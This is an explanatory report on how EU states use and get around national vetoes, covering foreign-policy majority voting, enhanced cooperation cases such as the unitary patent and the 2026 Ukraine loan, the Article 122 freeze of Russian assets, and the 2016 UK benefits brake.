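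Goldmann and Alemanno (2026), in *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy*, argue for a general switch to majority voting under Article 31(3). They argue that unanimity encourages the state with the strongest interest in a foreign country to obstruct EU policy towards it. A foreign power also needs only one friendly government to stop the other 26. Hungary under Orbán was the obvious example, but they point out that Germany has blocked sanctions against Israeli politicians and restrictions on trade with Israeli settlements. They add that majority voting could help governments change policies that no party at home dares to question.

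They also reject the claim that unanimity protects small states. In their view, large states can insist on their special interests, while small ones have to save their vetoes for what matters most. Ovádek's figures do not clearly support this, since most countries near the top of his list are small or medium-sized. But a large state may be able to keep a proposal off the agenda without casting a veto, and the list would not include such cases.

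Small states still have good reasons to be cautious about majority voting, since their partners could outvote the Baltic states on Russia or Cyprus on Turkey. There is also a constitutional argument for unanimity. Euronews notes that the treaties deliberately require it in foreign policy and oblige the EU to respect national identities, although no rule distinguishes a veto that protects a state's sovereignty from one used to bargain over something else. Bendiek, Kempin and von Ondarza (2018) warn in *Qualified Majority Voting and Flexible Integration for a More Effective CFSP?* that majority voting would be a problem if it weakened the EU's legitimacy among its members.

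Goldmann and Alemanno answer the concern about national identity by suggesting that the existing brake would still apply after a general switch to majority voting. They accept that Germany's commitment to Israel, which German leaders describe as part of the state's reason for existing, would probably count as a vital reason of national policy. Germany could then use the brake to stop the sanctions it now vetoes, which are their main example. They concede that the switch would make limited practical difference, and prefer to move some decisions into fields such as trade, where the Council already votes by majority.

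### After Orbán

Orbán lost power in April 2026, and Péter Magyar succeeded him. The change made it easier to agree on support for Ukraine. From March 2025 the European Council had issued statements on Ukraine for 26 states, without Hungary. At its June 2026 meeting all 27 were united, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Letter to Ms. Kaja Kallas* (2026).

But states continued to use their vetoes. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* reported that Magyar's government has also kept Ukraine from advancing towards membership. Goldmann and Alemanno write that Slovakia has partly taken over Hungary's role as the most pro-Russian government in the Council. In late August, Slovenia blocked a joint statement criticising Israel's plans to build settlements in a sensitive part of the West Bank. Slovenia and Germany both belonged to the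 group promoting majority voting, so even governments that want fewer vetoes use their own when a subject matters to them.

In early September, eleven states published a letter to the High Representative, Kaja Kallas. The signatories were Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. According to *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (Liboreiro, 2026), they asked governments to abstain constructively instead of casting vetoes, and to stop linking foreign policy decisions to "substantially unrelated" matters. Orbán had made such a link earlier in the year, when he blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine over a dispute about an oil pipeline. France and Ireland had made much the same objection to the UK's tactics over farm prices in 1982.

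The letter's signatories also accept that a state may use the emergency brake to oppose a majority decision for vital reasons, but Euractiv reports that they want it to justify those reasons clearly. They also want governments to raise concerns early enough for the others to consult them and seek a compromise. These political commitments would not change the treaty, so a state that gave a weak explanation could still stop the vote, though it might find it harder to win its partners' sympathy.

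Foreign ministers discussed the matter on 2 September in Wicklow, Ireland. Afterwards, Kallas told journalists that governments should look more seriously at constructive abstention as a way to "let others move if you do not agree", according to the EEAS's *Informal meeting of Foreign Affairs Ministers (GYMNICH)* (2026). She announced no agreement to extend majority voting. The Union of European Federalists' *Eleven governments recognise the veto problem* (2026) mentions that the European Parliament has brought a case before the Court of Justice to extend majority voting under Article 31(2), but gives no details.

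The Commission's proposal on sanctions followed on 6 October, Interfax-Ukraine reported. The eleven governments that signed the letter would need the other 16 to agree, including all three Baltic states. Liboreiro adds that many people expect the opportunity to close if Marine Le Pen, a strong Eurosceptic, wins the 2027 French presidential election.

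## How do the other states go ahead when one blocks?

Under the EU treaties, governments have two main ways around a veto. They can adopt the law among themselves through enhanced cooperation, which leaves the objecting state out. Or they can base the law on a different treaty article that requires only a qualified majority, in which case it also binds the objecting state.

### The rules of enhanced cooperation

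Governments created this procedure in the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, but no group used it until 2010. The present rules are in Article 20 of the Treaty on European Union and Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Suppose one government vetoes a law on family disputes that cross borders, a subject on which the Council decides unanimously. The supporters can then take these steps:

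1. At least nine states ask the Commission to propose enhanced cooperation. It may refuse, but must give its reasons.
2. The European Parliament gives or withholds its consent.
3. The Council decides whether to authorise the group. All 27 states vote, and a qualified majority is enough even if the law itself requires unanimity. Ministers must be satisfied that this is a last resort, because the EU as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable period.
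4. The participants agree on the law. Ministers from the other states may attend and speak, but not vote.

The last step still follows the usual voting rule for the subject, but only the participants' votes count. If family law requires unanimity, all the participants must agree. If the subject allows a qualified majority, 55% of the participants with 65% of their combined population can adopt the law, so five states out of nine may be enough.

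The law binds only the participating states, which also pay for it, except for the EU institutions' administrative costs. Participants must not damage the EU's internal market or discriminate in trade, and the other states must not impede them. Any state can join later if it accepts what the group has already adopted. The Commission has four months to confirm that the joining state meets the conditions.

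Nine states that want to go ahead also need other states to vote to authorise them, even if those states don't want to take part. An objector with enough allies for a blocking minority can therefore stop the group as well as the original law. In foreign policy, the Council must authorise enhanced cooperation unanimously, so a single state can veto that too.

The criminal law brakes remove this obstacle. Authorisation is automatic if the leaders disagree, so any nine supporters of the directive on access to a lawyer, even the smallest states, could start without a Commission proposal, the Parliament's consent or a vote of the 27. To pass the directive, they would still need a qualified majority among the nine and the approval of the whole European Parliament, including members from the state that pulled the brake.

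### Couples, patents and a court challenge

The Council or the treaty has authorised enhanced cooperation for at least six projects. The dates below start from when the Council recorded that it could not agree.

| Project | Deadlock | Authorisation | Adoption | States taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law applicable to divorce | June 2008 | July 2010 | December 2010 | 14 |
| Unitary patent | December 2010 | March 2011 | December 2012 | 25 |
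| Financial transaction tax | July 2012 | January 2013 | Never | 11 at first |
| Property of couples | December 2015 | June 2016 | June 2016 | 18 |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office | February 2017 | April 2017 | October 2017 | 20 |
| Loan to Ukraine | December 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 | 24 |

The divorce rules determine which country's law a court applies when a couple has ties to more than one state. Sweden opposed them because its courts might have had to apply foreign laws that made divorce harder. Fourteen states went ahead, and Lithuania, Greece and Estonia later joined them. Judges in those countries could apply the new rules even though Swedish courts kept their own.

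The rules on couples' property met a similar objection. They determine which country's courts and laws govern how spouses or registered partners divide what they own. Poland and Hungary were worried about having to recognise same-sex couples, so 18 other states adopted the rules without them. They did so less than seven months after the deadlock, because they could use texts that the whole Council had been negotiating since 2011.

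The unitary patent was meant to give inventors a single patent for all the participating countries, granted in English, French or German. Spain and Italy objected that this choice of languages would put their companies at a disadvantage. The treaty requires unanimity for the language rules, so either country could have blocked the project permanently. In March 2011 the other 25 states obtained authorisation to go ahead without them, and Spain and Italy asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation.

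They argued that the real purpose was to exclude them from the negotiations and evade the unanimity requirement. They also claimed that the Council had not treated enhanced cooperation as a last resort. The Court rejected the challenge on 16 April 2013. It held that nothing in the treaties prevents states from using enhanced cooperation on a subject that requires unanimity. On whether this was a last resort, it considered the Council best placed to judge if the members were still willing to compromise. Ministers had been negotiating over a common patent since 2000.

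This judgment affects every unanimity rule outside foreign policy. A government can use its veto to keep a law from binding its own country, but it has no right to stop other states from adopting it among themselves. Spain lost another case in May 2015, against the patent regulations, and Italy joined the group that September.

The participants then delayed the system themselves by putting the patent court in a separate agreement, which could not take effect until Germany and several others had ratified it. The German Federal Constitutional Court struck down Germany's first attempt to ratify it in 2020, and the system opened only in June 2023, more than ten years after the participants adopted the regulations.

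### The European Public Prosecutor's Office

One of these projects was referred to the European Council, much as happens after an emergency brake. In July 2013 the Commission proposed a European Public Prosecutor's Office to investigate and prosecute fraud against the EU budget. Until then, national authorities had handled such cases, some with little enthusiasm.

Article 86 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires unanimity in the Council to create the European Public Prosecutor's Office. If the Council is not unanimous, at least nine states can ask for the draft to go to the European Council, where the leaders have four months to reach a consensus. If they fail, at least nine states can go ahead with the same automatic authorisation that applies after a criminal law emergency brake. Supporters of the draft request this referral, whereas an opponent requests it under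 the emergency brake.

Resistance appeared early. By the autumn of 2013, 14 parliamentary chambers in 11 states had objected that the proposal took over work that belonged to national authorities. That was enough to oblige the Commission to review its proposal, which it decided to keep. Ministers spent more than three years redesigning the office, and gave each participating state a prosecutor in its governing college. Several governments still refused to join. The last stage was much faster:

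- **7 February 2017:** the Council recorded that it was not unanimous.
- **14 February:** 17 states asked for the draft to go to the European Council.
- **9 March:** the leaders discussed it and noted that they disagreed.
- **3 April:** 16 states gave notice that they would go ahead, which authorised them automatically.
- **12 October:** after the Parliament had given its consent, 20 states adopted the regulation.

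Adoption came eight months after the deadlock, and authorisation only 48 days after the request for referral. The leaders used just over three weeks of their four months. They had little reason to take longer, since the supporters needed a recorded disagreement to proceed and wanted one. After a real emergency brake, the leaders might try harder to win back the objecting state. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a willing group can move once the leaders disagree, but weak evidence of how long the leaders would first spend seeking agreement.

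The speed also depended on years of earlier negotiation. The office still had to hire staff and set up procedures, and it began work on 1 June 2021, more than three and a half years after the regulation. The Netherlands and Malta joined in 2018 and Poland and Sweden in 2024, which brought membership to 24.

States outside the office could still make its work harder, because fraud against the EU budget may run through several countries. In February 2022 the first European chief prosecutor, Laura Kövesi, complained to the Commission that Poland, which had not yet joined, was refusing to cooperate with her investigations. The participants had created the office without Poland's vote, but they needed its help to obtain evidence on Polish territory.

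### The loan to Ukraine

By late 2025 Ukraine was running out of money for 2026 and 2027. The Commission wanted to base a loan on Russian state assets frozen in the EU, but Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026) reported that Belgium, where most of these assets are held, blocked the plan. At their December summit, the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the capital markets instead. They promised in their conclusions (European Council, 2025) that the loan guarantee would not affect the financial obligations of the Czech Republic, Hungary or Slovakia.

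The other 24 states could have won a vote on the loan itself without enhanced cooperation, because financial aid to countries outside the EU requires only a qualified majority, which they easily had. But they also wanted to guarantee the loan with spare capacity in the EU budget, above the ceilings in the EU's long-term budget, and changing those ceilings requires unanimity. The three governments let that change through in return for the exemption.

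Events moved quickly after the summit:

- On 19 December the ambassadors found that the EU as a whole could not arrange the loan within a reasonable period.
- On 20 December the 24 states asked the Commission for a proposal.
- On 29 January 2026, after the Parliament had consented, the Council authorised the group.
- On 24 February it adopted the loan regulation, 68 days after the leaders' agreement.

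The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising enhanced cooperation* (2026) sets out in detail how the three outsiders are protected. They contribute nothing to the cost of the loan or to the guarantee, and the EU adjusts their payments into its budget if either leads to spending. A state that joins later must accept its share of any call on the guarantee, including for money the EU has already lent. Without this rule, a government could wait to see whether the loan went well before taking on any risk.

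The same decision records that the loan required both enhanced cooperation and a unanimous change to the long-term budget. Hungary was outside the group but still had a vote on the budget, so the plan was vulnerable if Hungary broke a promise it had made in December.

In late January an attack damaged the Druzhba pipeline, which carries Russian oil across Ukraine to Hungary and Slovakia. Ukraine blamed a Russian drone, while Hungary and Slovakia blamed Ukraine for not resuming deliveries. In February Hungary vetoed the budget change, the only one of the loan's three acts that required unanimity (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU accuses Hungary of disloyalty for vetoing €90 billion loan to Ukraine*).

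António Costa, the president of the European Council, wrote to Viktor Orbán that leaders who reach a consensus are bound by it and that breaking it violates the duty of sincere cooperation. Orbán replied that Ukraine was endangering Hungary's energy supply. He was trailing in the polls before an April election, and the Swedish foreign minister told Euronews she did not think the timing was a coincidence. Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute, told Kiorri she believed no state had previously vetoed a decision after agreeing not to.

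A court case could hardly have helped in time, because the EU hoped to make its first payment in early April. In March it offered to pay for repairs to the pipeline, according to Michigan Public's *EU offers to pay Ukraine to fix oil pipeline* (2026). Orbán replied that there would be no money without oil.

He lost the election on 12 April. The Council opened a written vote on the budget change on 22 April, and oil reached Hungary and Slovakia again on the 23rd. All 27 governments voted in favour that day (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2093*, 2026). The Council also made €45 billion available for 2026, with the support of all 24 participants (EEAS, *Council finalises €90 billion support loan to Ukraine*), and adopted a sanctions package that Hungary and Slovakia had blocked over the same dispute.

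It is hard to tell whether the oil or the election mattered more, because the two came within eleven days of each other and Orbán's government was still in office when Hungary voted. Orbán had made oil his condition all along, so Hungary got what it asked for, although Ukraine had said it was already working on repairs. Because of the veto, the last act came 58 days after the loan regulation. That delay was serious for a country at war, but the EU could still meet its own deadline of paying out in the second quarter of 2026.

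The 24 could probably have avoided this risk. The Commission's original plan of December 2025 included a fallback in which individual states would voluntarily guarantee the borrowing, without a change to the long-term budget. Hungary could not have vetoed those guarantees. But each participant would have had to back the loan with its own finances, and some had supported the original plan only on condition that it used the EU budget.

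The exemption also caused resentment. On 18 November 2026 the Commission proposed a further €45 billion loan for 2027, assuming that all 27 states would take part. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz insisted that the whole EU finance it, and several other leaders agreed. The Kyiv Independent's *'Solidarity' and winter top EU agenda* quotes a senior official as saying that ambassadors regarded the first exemption as a one-off.

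At their summit on 26 and 27 November, the leaders put off the decision on the loan until December. Costa said that 24 states supported it, but Bulgaria, one of the 24, wanted to join only the non-military part. Kyiv Independent's *Why Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, and Slovakia are complicating the latest EU push* names the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia as the three holdouts, which hoped for the same exemption as before. Slovakia promised not to block the loan, according to UNN's *24 EU countries supported a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine* (2026).

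### Freezing Russian assets by majority vote

Enhanced cooperation would have been useless for keeping Russia's money frozen. If the country holding the money had not joined the other 26 states in freezing it, that country could have handed it back. The measure had to bind every member state, so the Council changed the legal basis instead.

EU sanctions had immobilised more than €200 billion belonging to the Russian central bank, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The Council had to renew these sanctions unanimously every six months, so one government could have released the money.

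On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to prohibit any transfer of the assets to the central bank. The article allows the Council to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban, but it binds them too. The European Parliament's *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (2025) explains that the Parliament plays no part in such decisions, which has led to criticism that they lack democratic legitimacy.

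The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) justifies the ban on economic grounds. Russia would probably spend the money on its war and on sabotage and cyberattacks in the EU, which would disrupt business and force governments to spend more on defence, refugees and aid to Ukraine. The ban is to end when Russia stops the war, pays enough reparations and no longer poses a serious economic risk.

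If governments disagree, the freeze now continues instead of lapsing. It ends only if the Commission proposes to end it and a qualified majority agrees, so a blocking minority can keep the money frozen. Hungary's veto over the renewal of the old sanctions no longer gives it power over these assets.

The legality of the change is less clear. The Court of Justice chooses between legal bases by looking at a measure's "centre of gravity", meaning its main aim and content. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, for which the treaties require unanimity, and calls it permanent in practice. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025), a study for a Swedish research institute, describes the regulation as a legal workaround that may last indefinitely.

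The objection has some force. The economic damage ministers described is real, but nearly all of it would come from Russia's military and covert action, so their economic argument depends on a security argument. But wars do cause economic emergencies, and governments have relied heavily on Article 122 in recent crises. Calleja, Maxian Rusche and Shipley, who wrote *EU Emergency* from experience in the Commission's legal service, call the article central to the EU's crisis response but acknowledge that its limits need defining.

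At the end of February 2026, the Russian central bank asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the regulation (case T-150/26; Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). According to The Moscow Times (2026), the bank claimed that the Council should have decided unanimously and had violated the bank's property rights, access to justice and immunity as a state institution. According to Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets*, the bank later brought a second case against the loan regulation because the EU reserved a right to use the frozen assets to service the debt. There is no known ruling in either case. If the bank won the first, the freeze would presumably depend on unanimous renewals again.

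Governments have used the same method elsewhere. Goldmann and Alemanno point out on Verfassungsblog that the EU is phasing out Russian fossil fuels under its trade powers. They want it to treat goods from Israeli settlements the same way, and think trade law could even cover some sanctions on whole countries. But the Council can't use this method for every foreign policy decision. A joint statement on a rigged election, for example, has no plausible basis in trade or economic policy, so one state can still veto it.

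### When going ahead works

A group can go ahead most easily when its members can keep the benefits to themselves and do not need the objector's consent later. The rules on divorce and couples' property meet both conditions almost perfectly. A French court can apply them whether or not a Swedish or Polish court does, and all 27 states do not have to vote again. The unitary patent comes close, since it gives an inventor no protection in Spain.

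Governments can also avoid a later veto by writing a treaty of their own. In December 2011 the UK refused to amend the EU treaties to include stricter budget rules. Twenty-five of the 27 members signed a separate agreement, the Fiscal Compact, in March 2012. It would take effect once 12 of the 17 euro states had ratified it, so no single parliament could stop it.

If the loan helps Ukraine hold off Russia, Hungary and Slovakia are safer too, at no cost to themselves. The 24 went ahead because they considered the loan worth paying for even if three states paid nothing. Free riding therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a group from acting, but it makes the members less willing to do so again, as their leaders made clear in November 2026. Needing Hungary's consent later did more damage, because it let one exempt state hold up money the others had already agreed to provide.

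The financial transaction tax is the hardest case for this explanation. In 2011 the Commission proposed that every member should tax trades in shares and bonds at 0.1% and trades in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset, at 0.01%. The UK and Sweden were among the opponents, and tax laws require unanimity. Eleven states, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, got authorisation to go ahead in January 2013. The UK challenged the authorisation before the Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in April 2014 because the participants had not yet decided what they would tax. The eleven never adopted the tax, even though the outsiders could no longer veto it.

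One problem was that traders might avoid the tax by moving their business to London or Luxembourg, leaving the participating states with less revenue and fewer jobs in finance. To prevent this, the Commission proposed taxing foreign banks when they traded with customers in a participating state. In September 2013 the Council's lawyers advised that this would infringe the rights of non-participating states.

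But France, Italy and Spain have each introduced a national tax on trades in the shares of large domestic companies, which applies wherever the buyer is, so a narrow tax is clearly possible without the cooperation of other financial centres. The more basic problem was that the participants disagreed about what to tax, especially derivatives. Enhanced cooperation had removed the UK's veto, but each of the eleven participants still had one. The treaty allowed them to switch to majority voting if they all agreed, but they never did. Estonia withdrew from the talks in December 2015, and the remaining ten, still above the minimum of nine, did not reach agreement.

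## What was the emergency brake offered to the United Kingdom in 2016?

Enhanced cooperation helps states that want a new law, but in 2015 the UK wanted relief from an existing one. EU law gives workers from other member states the same access as nationals to in-work benefits, which top up low earnings. In the UK these were mainly tax credits and housing benefit. According to *Explaining the EU deal* (2016), by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, Prime Minister David Cameron, who had promised a referendum on EU membership, proposed that people from other EU countries should have to live and contribute in the UK for four years before receiving these benefits.

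On 19 February 2016 the 28 EU leaders agreed on a "new settlement" that gave David Cameron a temporary and conditional version of what he had asked for. Politicians called it an emergency brake, but unlike the brakes in the treaties, it would have suspended a duty already in force, and the UK could not have used it alone.

### From notification to authorisation

The brake required a new law. According to the European Council's conclusions (2016), the Commission would propose an amendment to the 2011 regulation on the free movement of workers as soon as the settlement took effect. The governments promised to do all they could to adopt it quickly. But the European Parliament also had to approve it, and Peers (2016), in *Renegotiation by the UK of its constitutional relationship with the EU*, points out that the Parliament was not a party to the settlement.

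With the law in place, a state would have taken these steps:

1. It notifies the Commission and the Council that exceptional numbers of workers have arrived from other member states over a long period. It must also claim that this affects essential aspects of its social security system, causes serious and lasting difficulties in its labour market, or puts excessive pressure on its public services.
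2. The Commission examines the notification and the reasons. If it accepts them, it proposes a restriction.
3. The Council decides whether to authorise the restriction. The settlement does not give a voting rule, but Peers presumes that a qualified majority would have been enough, so no single state could have vetoed the request.
4. The state restricts in-work benefits, but only "to the extent necessary".

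The restriction could have lasted up to four years for each newly arrived worker, counted from the start of employment. The worker would have been completely excluded from benefits at first, then gradually given more of the normal amount. The restriction would have covered only workers who arrived within a seven-year period. Peers notes that the UK could also have limited the number of workers from the new member states for seven years after the 2004 enlargement.

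If the seven years had begun in January 2018, a Polish cleaner who arrived and started work that month might have received no tax credits at first, then a growing share until January 2022. Another who did so in December 2024 could apparently have faced restrictions until December 2028. However, the research institute NIESR describes the arrangement in *Analysing the UK's deal* as expiring entirely after seven years, and Peers also expected the restrictions to end within that time. The text seems to allow restrictions to continue beyond the seven years, because it applies that period to arrivals, but it also gives the authorisation a "limited duration" without specifying one.

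Peers lists other questions the leaders left for the legislation. They did not settle how long a state would have to wait before using the brake again, whether someone who came back after a year in Poland would count as newly arrived, or whether the four years would keep running while a worker was between jobs.

### The Commission's promise

Cameron had to defend the deal in a referendum campaign, so he needed more than a right to apply. The Commission therefore added a declaration that the UK's situation already met the conditions and that the UK could trigger the mechanism "in the full expectation of obtaining approval". Before the leaders had agreed on the final text, the British government told Parliament that it could implement the restriction shortly after the referendum, according to parliamentary records republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2016).

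The Commission was prepared to treat the UK's situation as exceptional mainly because the UK had not made full use of the transitional limits on workers from new member states. The situation therefore came partly from a choice a British government made in 2004. The leaders had worded the conditions to allow this, since they mentioned inflows resulting from "past policies" after earlier enlargements.

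Peers objects that nothing in the deal suggests the other states, which would have made the final decision, shared the Commission's view. They had indeed not promised to vote for a British request. But the leaders had listed the declaration among the arrangements they jointly called an appropriate response to British concerns, so a government that later voted against the request would have been expected to explain why. The Commission had also committed itself on the step it controlled, the proposal to the Council. The UK's first use of the brake was therefore almost settled in advance, provided the law passed. No other state had a similar promise, and the UK had none for a second use.

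The Court of Justice could still have annulled the benefits law if it conflicted with the treaties. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) considered the settlement binding on governments under international law, and the UK government's policy paper *The best of both worlds* described it as irreversible without British consent. But the House of Commons Library (2016) warned, in a briefing quoted by the law firm Cooley, that the leaders' decision did not bind the EU institutions and could not guarantee every outcome the leaders envisaged.

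Peers thought a restriction based directly on nationality would be hard to defend. It would have had a better chance if it had also applied to British citizens returning from abroad. That would have made it indirect discrimination, meaning a rule that does not mention nationality but affects foreigners more. The Court had recently accepted that protecting public finances could justify indirect discrimination against people who were not working, and Peers believed the argument might extend to workers.

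The need for authorisation also meant that the UK would suffer from delay. A government that uses the criminal law brake can wait, because the draft it dislikes is suspended. The UK would have kept paying full benefits while the Commission examined its evidence and the Council voted, and the settlement set no deadline for either. Requiring authorisation protected workers from a hasty or unjustified restriction, but it made the brake less appealing to British voters. The think tank IPPR reported in its *Statement on EU deal* that research participants in Peterborough, an English city, were unimpressed by the draft brake, particularly once they learned that other states had to authorise it. They were not a national sample, but their reaction shows why Cameron valued the Commission's declaration.

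### How many people and how much money?

*EU Migration, Welfare Benefits and EU Membership* (Sumption and Altorjai, 2016) uses official records and a labour survey to estimate how many people the brake would have affected if it had already been in place. In March 2014, about 317,700 families with at least one EU adult were claiming tax credits. Of these, 84,000 included someone who had arrived in the previous four years. Sumption and Altorjai did not expect the brake to apply to couples in which one partner had unrestricted access to benefits, which left 61,000 families with about 88,000 adults.

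The share of recent migrants on benefits was more controversial. The government said that about 40% of recent arrivals from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, were in households supported by benefits. Sumption and Altorjai put the share of recently arrived EU adults receiving tax credits at between 10% and 20%. These estimates count different things:

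| Estimate | Share of recent arrivals | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Labour survey, 2015 | 10% | Adults who reported receiving tax credits |
| Tax credit records, March 2014 | 15% | Adults in families made up only of recent arrivals |
| Tax credit records, March 2014 | 19% | All recently arrived adults in families with tax credits |
| Government data, March 2013, adults only | 31–36% | Adults in households with any in-work or out-of-work benefit |
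| Government data, March 2013 | 37–45% | The same, plus children |

The survey figure is probably too low, because people tend to under-report tax credits. The 15% and 19% are probably too high, because they come from dividing official claim numbers by a survey estimate of the migrant population that misses people in hostels and similar housing. The government's figure is the least useful for judging the brake, because it included children, as well as out-of-work benefits that the brake would not have affected. These differences do not fully explain the gap. In the labour survey, only 17% of recently arrived adults reported a benefit other than child benefit in early 2013, about half the government's share for adults.

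NIESR, which also disputed the 40%, reported in *Recent EU migration to the UK* that the UK Statistics Authority was very displeased with the prime minister's office for using an unpublished statistic. Ministers kept using the figure. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the brake would affect migration, the minister Lord Freud cited the 40%, according to Parallel Parliament.

According to *Tax Credit Statistics on EEA Nationals*, from the British tax authority HMRC, families with at least one EEA adult received £1.745 billion of the £20.169 billion that the UK spent on tax credits for working families in 2013–14. But most of these families had been in the country too long for the brake to affect them. Families with a recently arrived adult received £5,900 on average, and 8,000 of them received more than £10,000.

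If the 61,000 families claimed that average, their tax credits came to about £360 million a year, less than 2% of what the UK spent on tax credits for working families. This rough figure leaves out housing benefit. The brake would have saved less than this because of the taper, and the savings would have taken several years to build up because people already in the UK would have kept their benefits.

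The losses would have fallen mainly on low-paid parents. Sumption and Altorjai calculated that a single person without children stopped qualifying for tax credits at about 38 hours a week on the minimum wage. A couple who each worked 35 hours a week on that wage, with two children and £150 a week in childcare costs, could receive £8,990 a year.

### Would it have reduced migration?

Most of the specialists who commented doubted that the brake would reduce migration much. In December 2015 Sir Stephen Nickell, an economist at the official budget forecaster, told a parliamentary committee that he expected changes to benefit rules to have "not much" effect. The BBC's *EU migration* reports that he admitted he had not investigated the question, though he cited considerable evidence that jobs and pay influenced migration. Even Migration Watch UK, which campaigns for lower immigration, reached a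 similar conclusion in *In-work Benefit Restrictions And Eu Migrants To The Uk*. It argued that most recent EU migrants had no dependent children and so could not claim much.

Full Fact's *Would restricting in-work benefits to EU migrants reduce immigration?* (2015) found no direct evidence that benefits were a main reason for many migrants to come. It concluded that the restriction was therefore far from certain to make the huge difference expected by its supporters, who thought benefits attracted people.

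Sumption and Altorjai accept that some parents might have taken benefits into account. But most recent arrivals received none, and some of those who did would have come anyway for the higher wages. Of the EU citizens who moved to the UK for at least a year, 71% said they were coming for work, and 58% of those already had a job lined up. The government also planned to raise the minimum wage from £6.70 to about £9 an hour by 2020, which would have reduced many workers' tax credits even without the brake. The sceptics had the better case, although nobody had tested how migrants would respond to such a restriction.

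### More discussion for states outside the banking union

The settlement contained another device, meant to address the UK's fear that the 19 member states that used the euro, out of 28, would outvote it on financial rules. The euro states had also formed a banking union, in which the European Central Bank supervises banks and a common authority deals with those that fail. Other states could join, but the UK had not.

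A draft Council decision in the settlement would have let a single state outside the banking union demand further discussion before the Council adopted a law by qualified majority. It applied to laws on managing the banking union or on the consequences of closer integration among the euro states. The objecting state would have had to explain how the law breached the settlement's principles, such as the ban on discriminating against firms because of their country's currency. The draft supplemented the Ioannina mechanism, which only a group of states can trigger.

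If the euro states had supported a law requiring banks to settle certain trades inside the euro area, the UK could have argued that it discriminated against firms in London. The Council would then have had to look for a solution, as it must under the Ioannina mechanism. The minister chairing the Council could have asked the national leaders to discuss the matter before it returned to the Council. Unlike under an emergency brake, this referral was optional, and the leaders did not have to agree before ministers could vote. Under the draft, a referral could not amount to a veto. The Council also had to take account of urgency, so the discussion might have been short during a banking crisis.

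### After the vote to leave

The settlement lapsed when the UK voted to leave the EU on 23 June 2016. It was to take effect only when the British government told the Council's secretary-general that the UK had decided to remain, and EU leaders had agreed in February that the arrangements would cease to exist if the UK voted to leave. On 24 June, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker confirmed that the arrangements had ended and ruled out any renegotiation, Euronews reported. The foreign ministers of the six founding states repeated on 25 June that the agreement had ended, according to the Luxembourg government's *Common Statement by the Six founding members of EU* (2016).

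The UK had registered the agreement as a treaty with the United Nations in February. The UN's entry for the European Council's *Decision of the Heads of State or Government* (2016) lists 19 February as the date it entered into force. The registration and the date made no practical difference, because everything in the text depended on the British notification. The Commission never had to propose the benefits law, and the Council never adopted the decision on the banking union.

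The referendum result is poor evidence about the brake, because people voted on membership as a whole. We also cannot know how fast the Council would have authorised a restriction, or whether the Court would have upheld it. The negotiations are more informative. Although the EU risked losing one of its largest members, the other governments did not let the UK decide alone to suspend equal treatment. They offered a time-limited restriction that needed their approval, and accepted a Commission declaration that made the first approval very likely.

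## Why are these devices so rarely used, and do they still change decisions?

The benefits brake offered to the UK never came into force. Governments have hardly used most of the other devices either, although they cast ordinary vetoes fairly often.

| Device | Who can trigger it | What it stops, and for how long | Known uses and threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto under unanimity | One state | A decision, for as long as the state objects | 48 reported vetoes from June 2011 to March 2026 |
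| Luxembourg veto | One state, if allies help it form a blocking minority | A majority decision, for as long as the allies hold | Perhaps ten invocations in the 15 years after 1966; nine cases from 1978 to 2014, including threats; last known success in 1999 |
| Ioannina mechanism, 1995 to 2004 | Opponents with 23 votes, three short of blocking | A vote, for a "reasonable time" | One use, in 1995; perhaps one failed attempt |
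| Ioannina mechanism, since 2014 | Now eight states, or states with 19.25% of the population | The same | None known |
| Criminal law brakes | One state | A draft law, for up to four months; nine or more states may then adopt it without the objector | None known |
| Social security brake | One state | A draft law, permanently if the leaders do not agree within four months | None known |
| Foreign policy brake | One state, citing vital reasons | A majority vote, with no time limit | None known |
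| Constructive abstention | One state or several, up to a limit | Nothing, but the state need not apply the decision | At least three decisions since 2008 |
| Benefits brake of 2016 | One state, with EU approval | An existing duty, for up to four years per worker | Never in force |
| Banking union safeguard of 2016 | One state outside the banking union | A vote, while the Council looks for a solution | Never in force |

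The true numbers may be higher, because governments can make threats in private. But the press reports roughly three vetoes a year where unanimity applies, so governments are clearly willing to obstruct their partners, even though they rarely use the devices that would protect them against a majority.

### Four possible reasons

The devices may work as threats. If a minister warns early that a draft would damage her country's courts, the other governments may soften it until she has no reason to pull the brake. The brake could then change many laws without anyone using it.

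Using a device may also do a government more harm than good, because a minister who pulls a brake has to hold out alone against partners whose support she will need on other matters. IEP@BU's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* applies this reasoning to ordinary vetoes, arguing that Hungary and its allies let two major decisions through in December 2025 because obstructing almost everyone else had become too damaging. One of its examples is wrong, since Hungary and Slovakia did vote against the long-term freeze on Russian assets and lost. Two months later, Hungary vetoed the budget change for the Ukraine loan. A veto does have political drawbacks, but a government facing an election may accept them.

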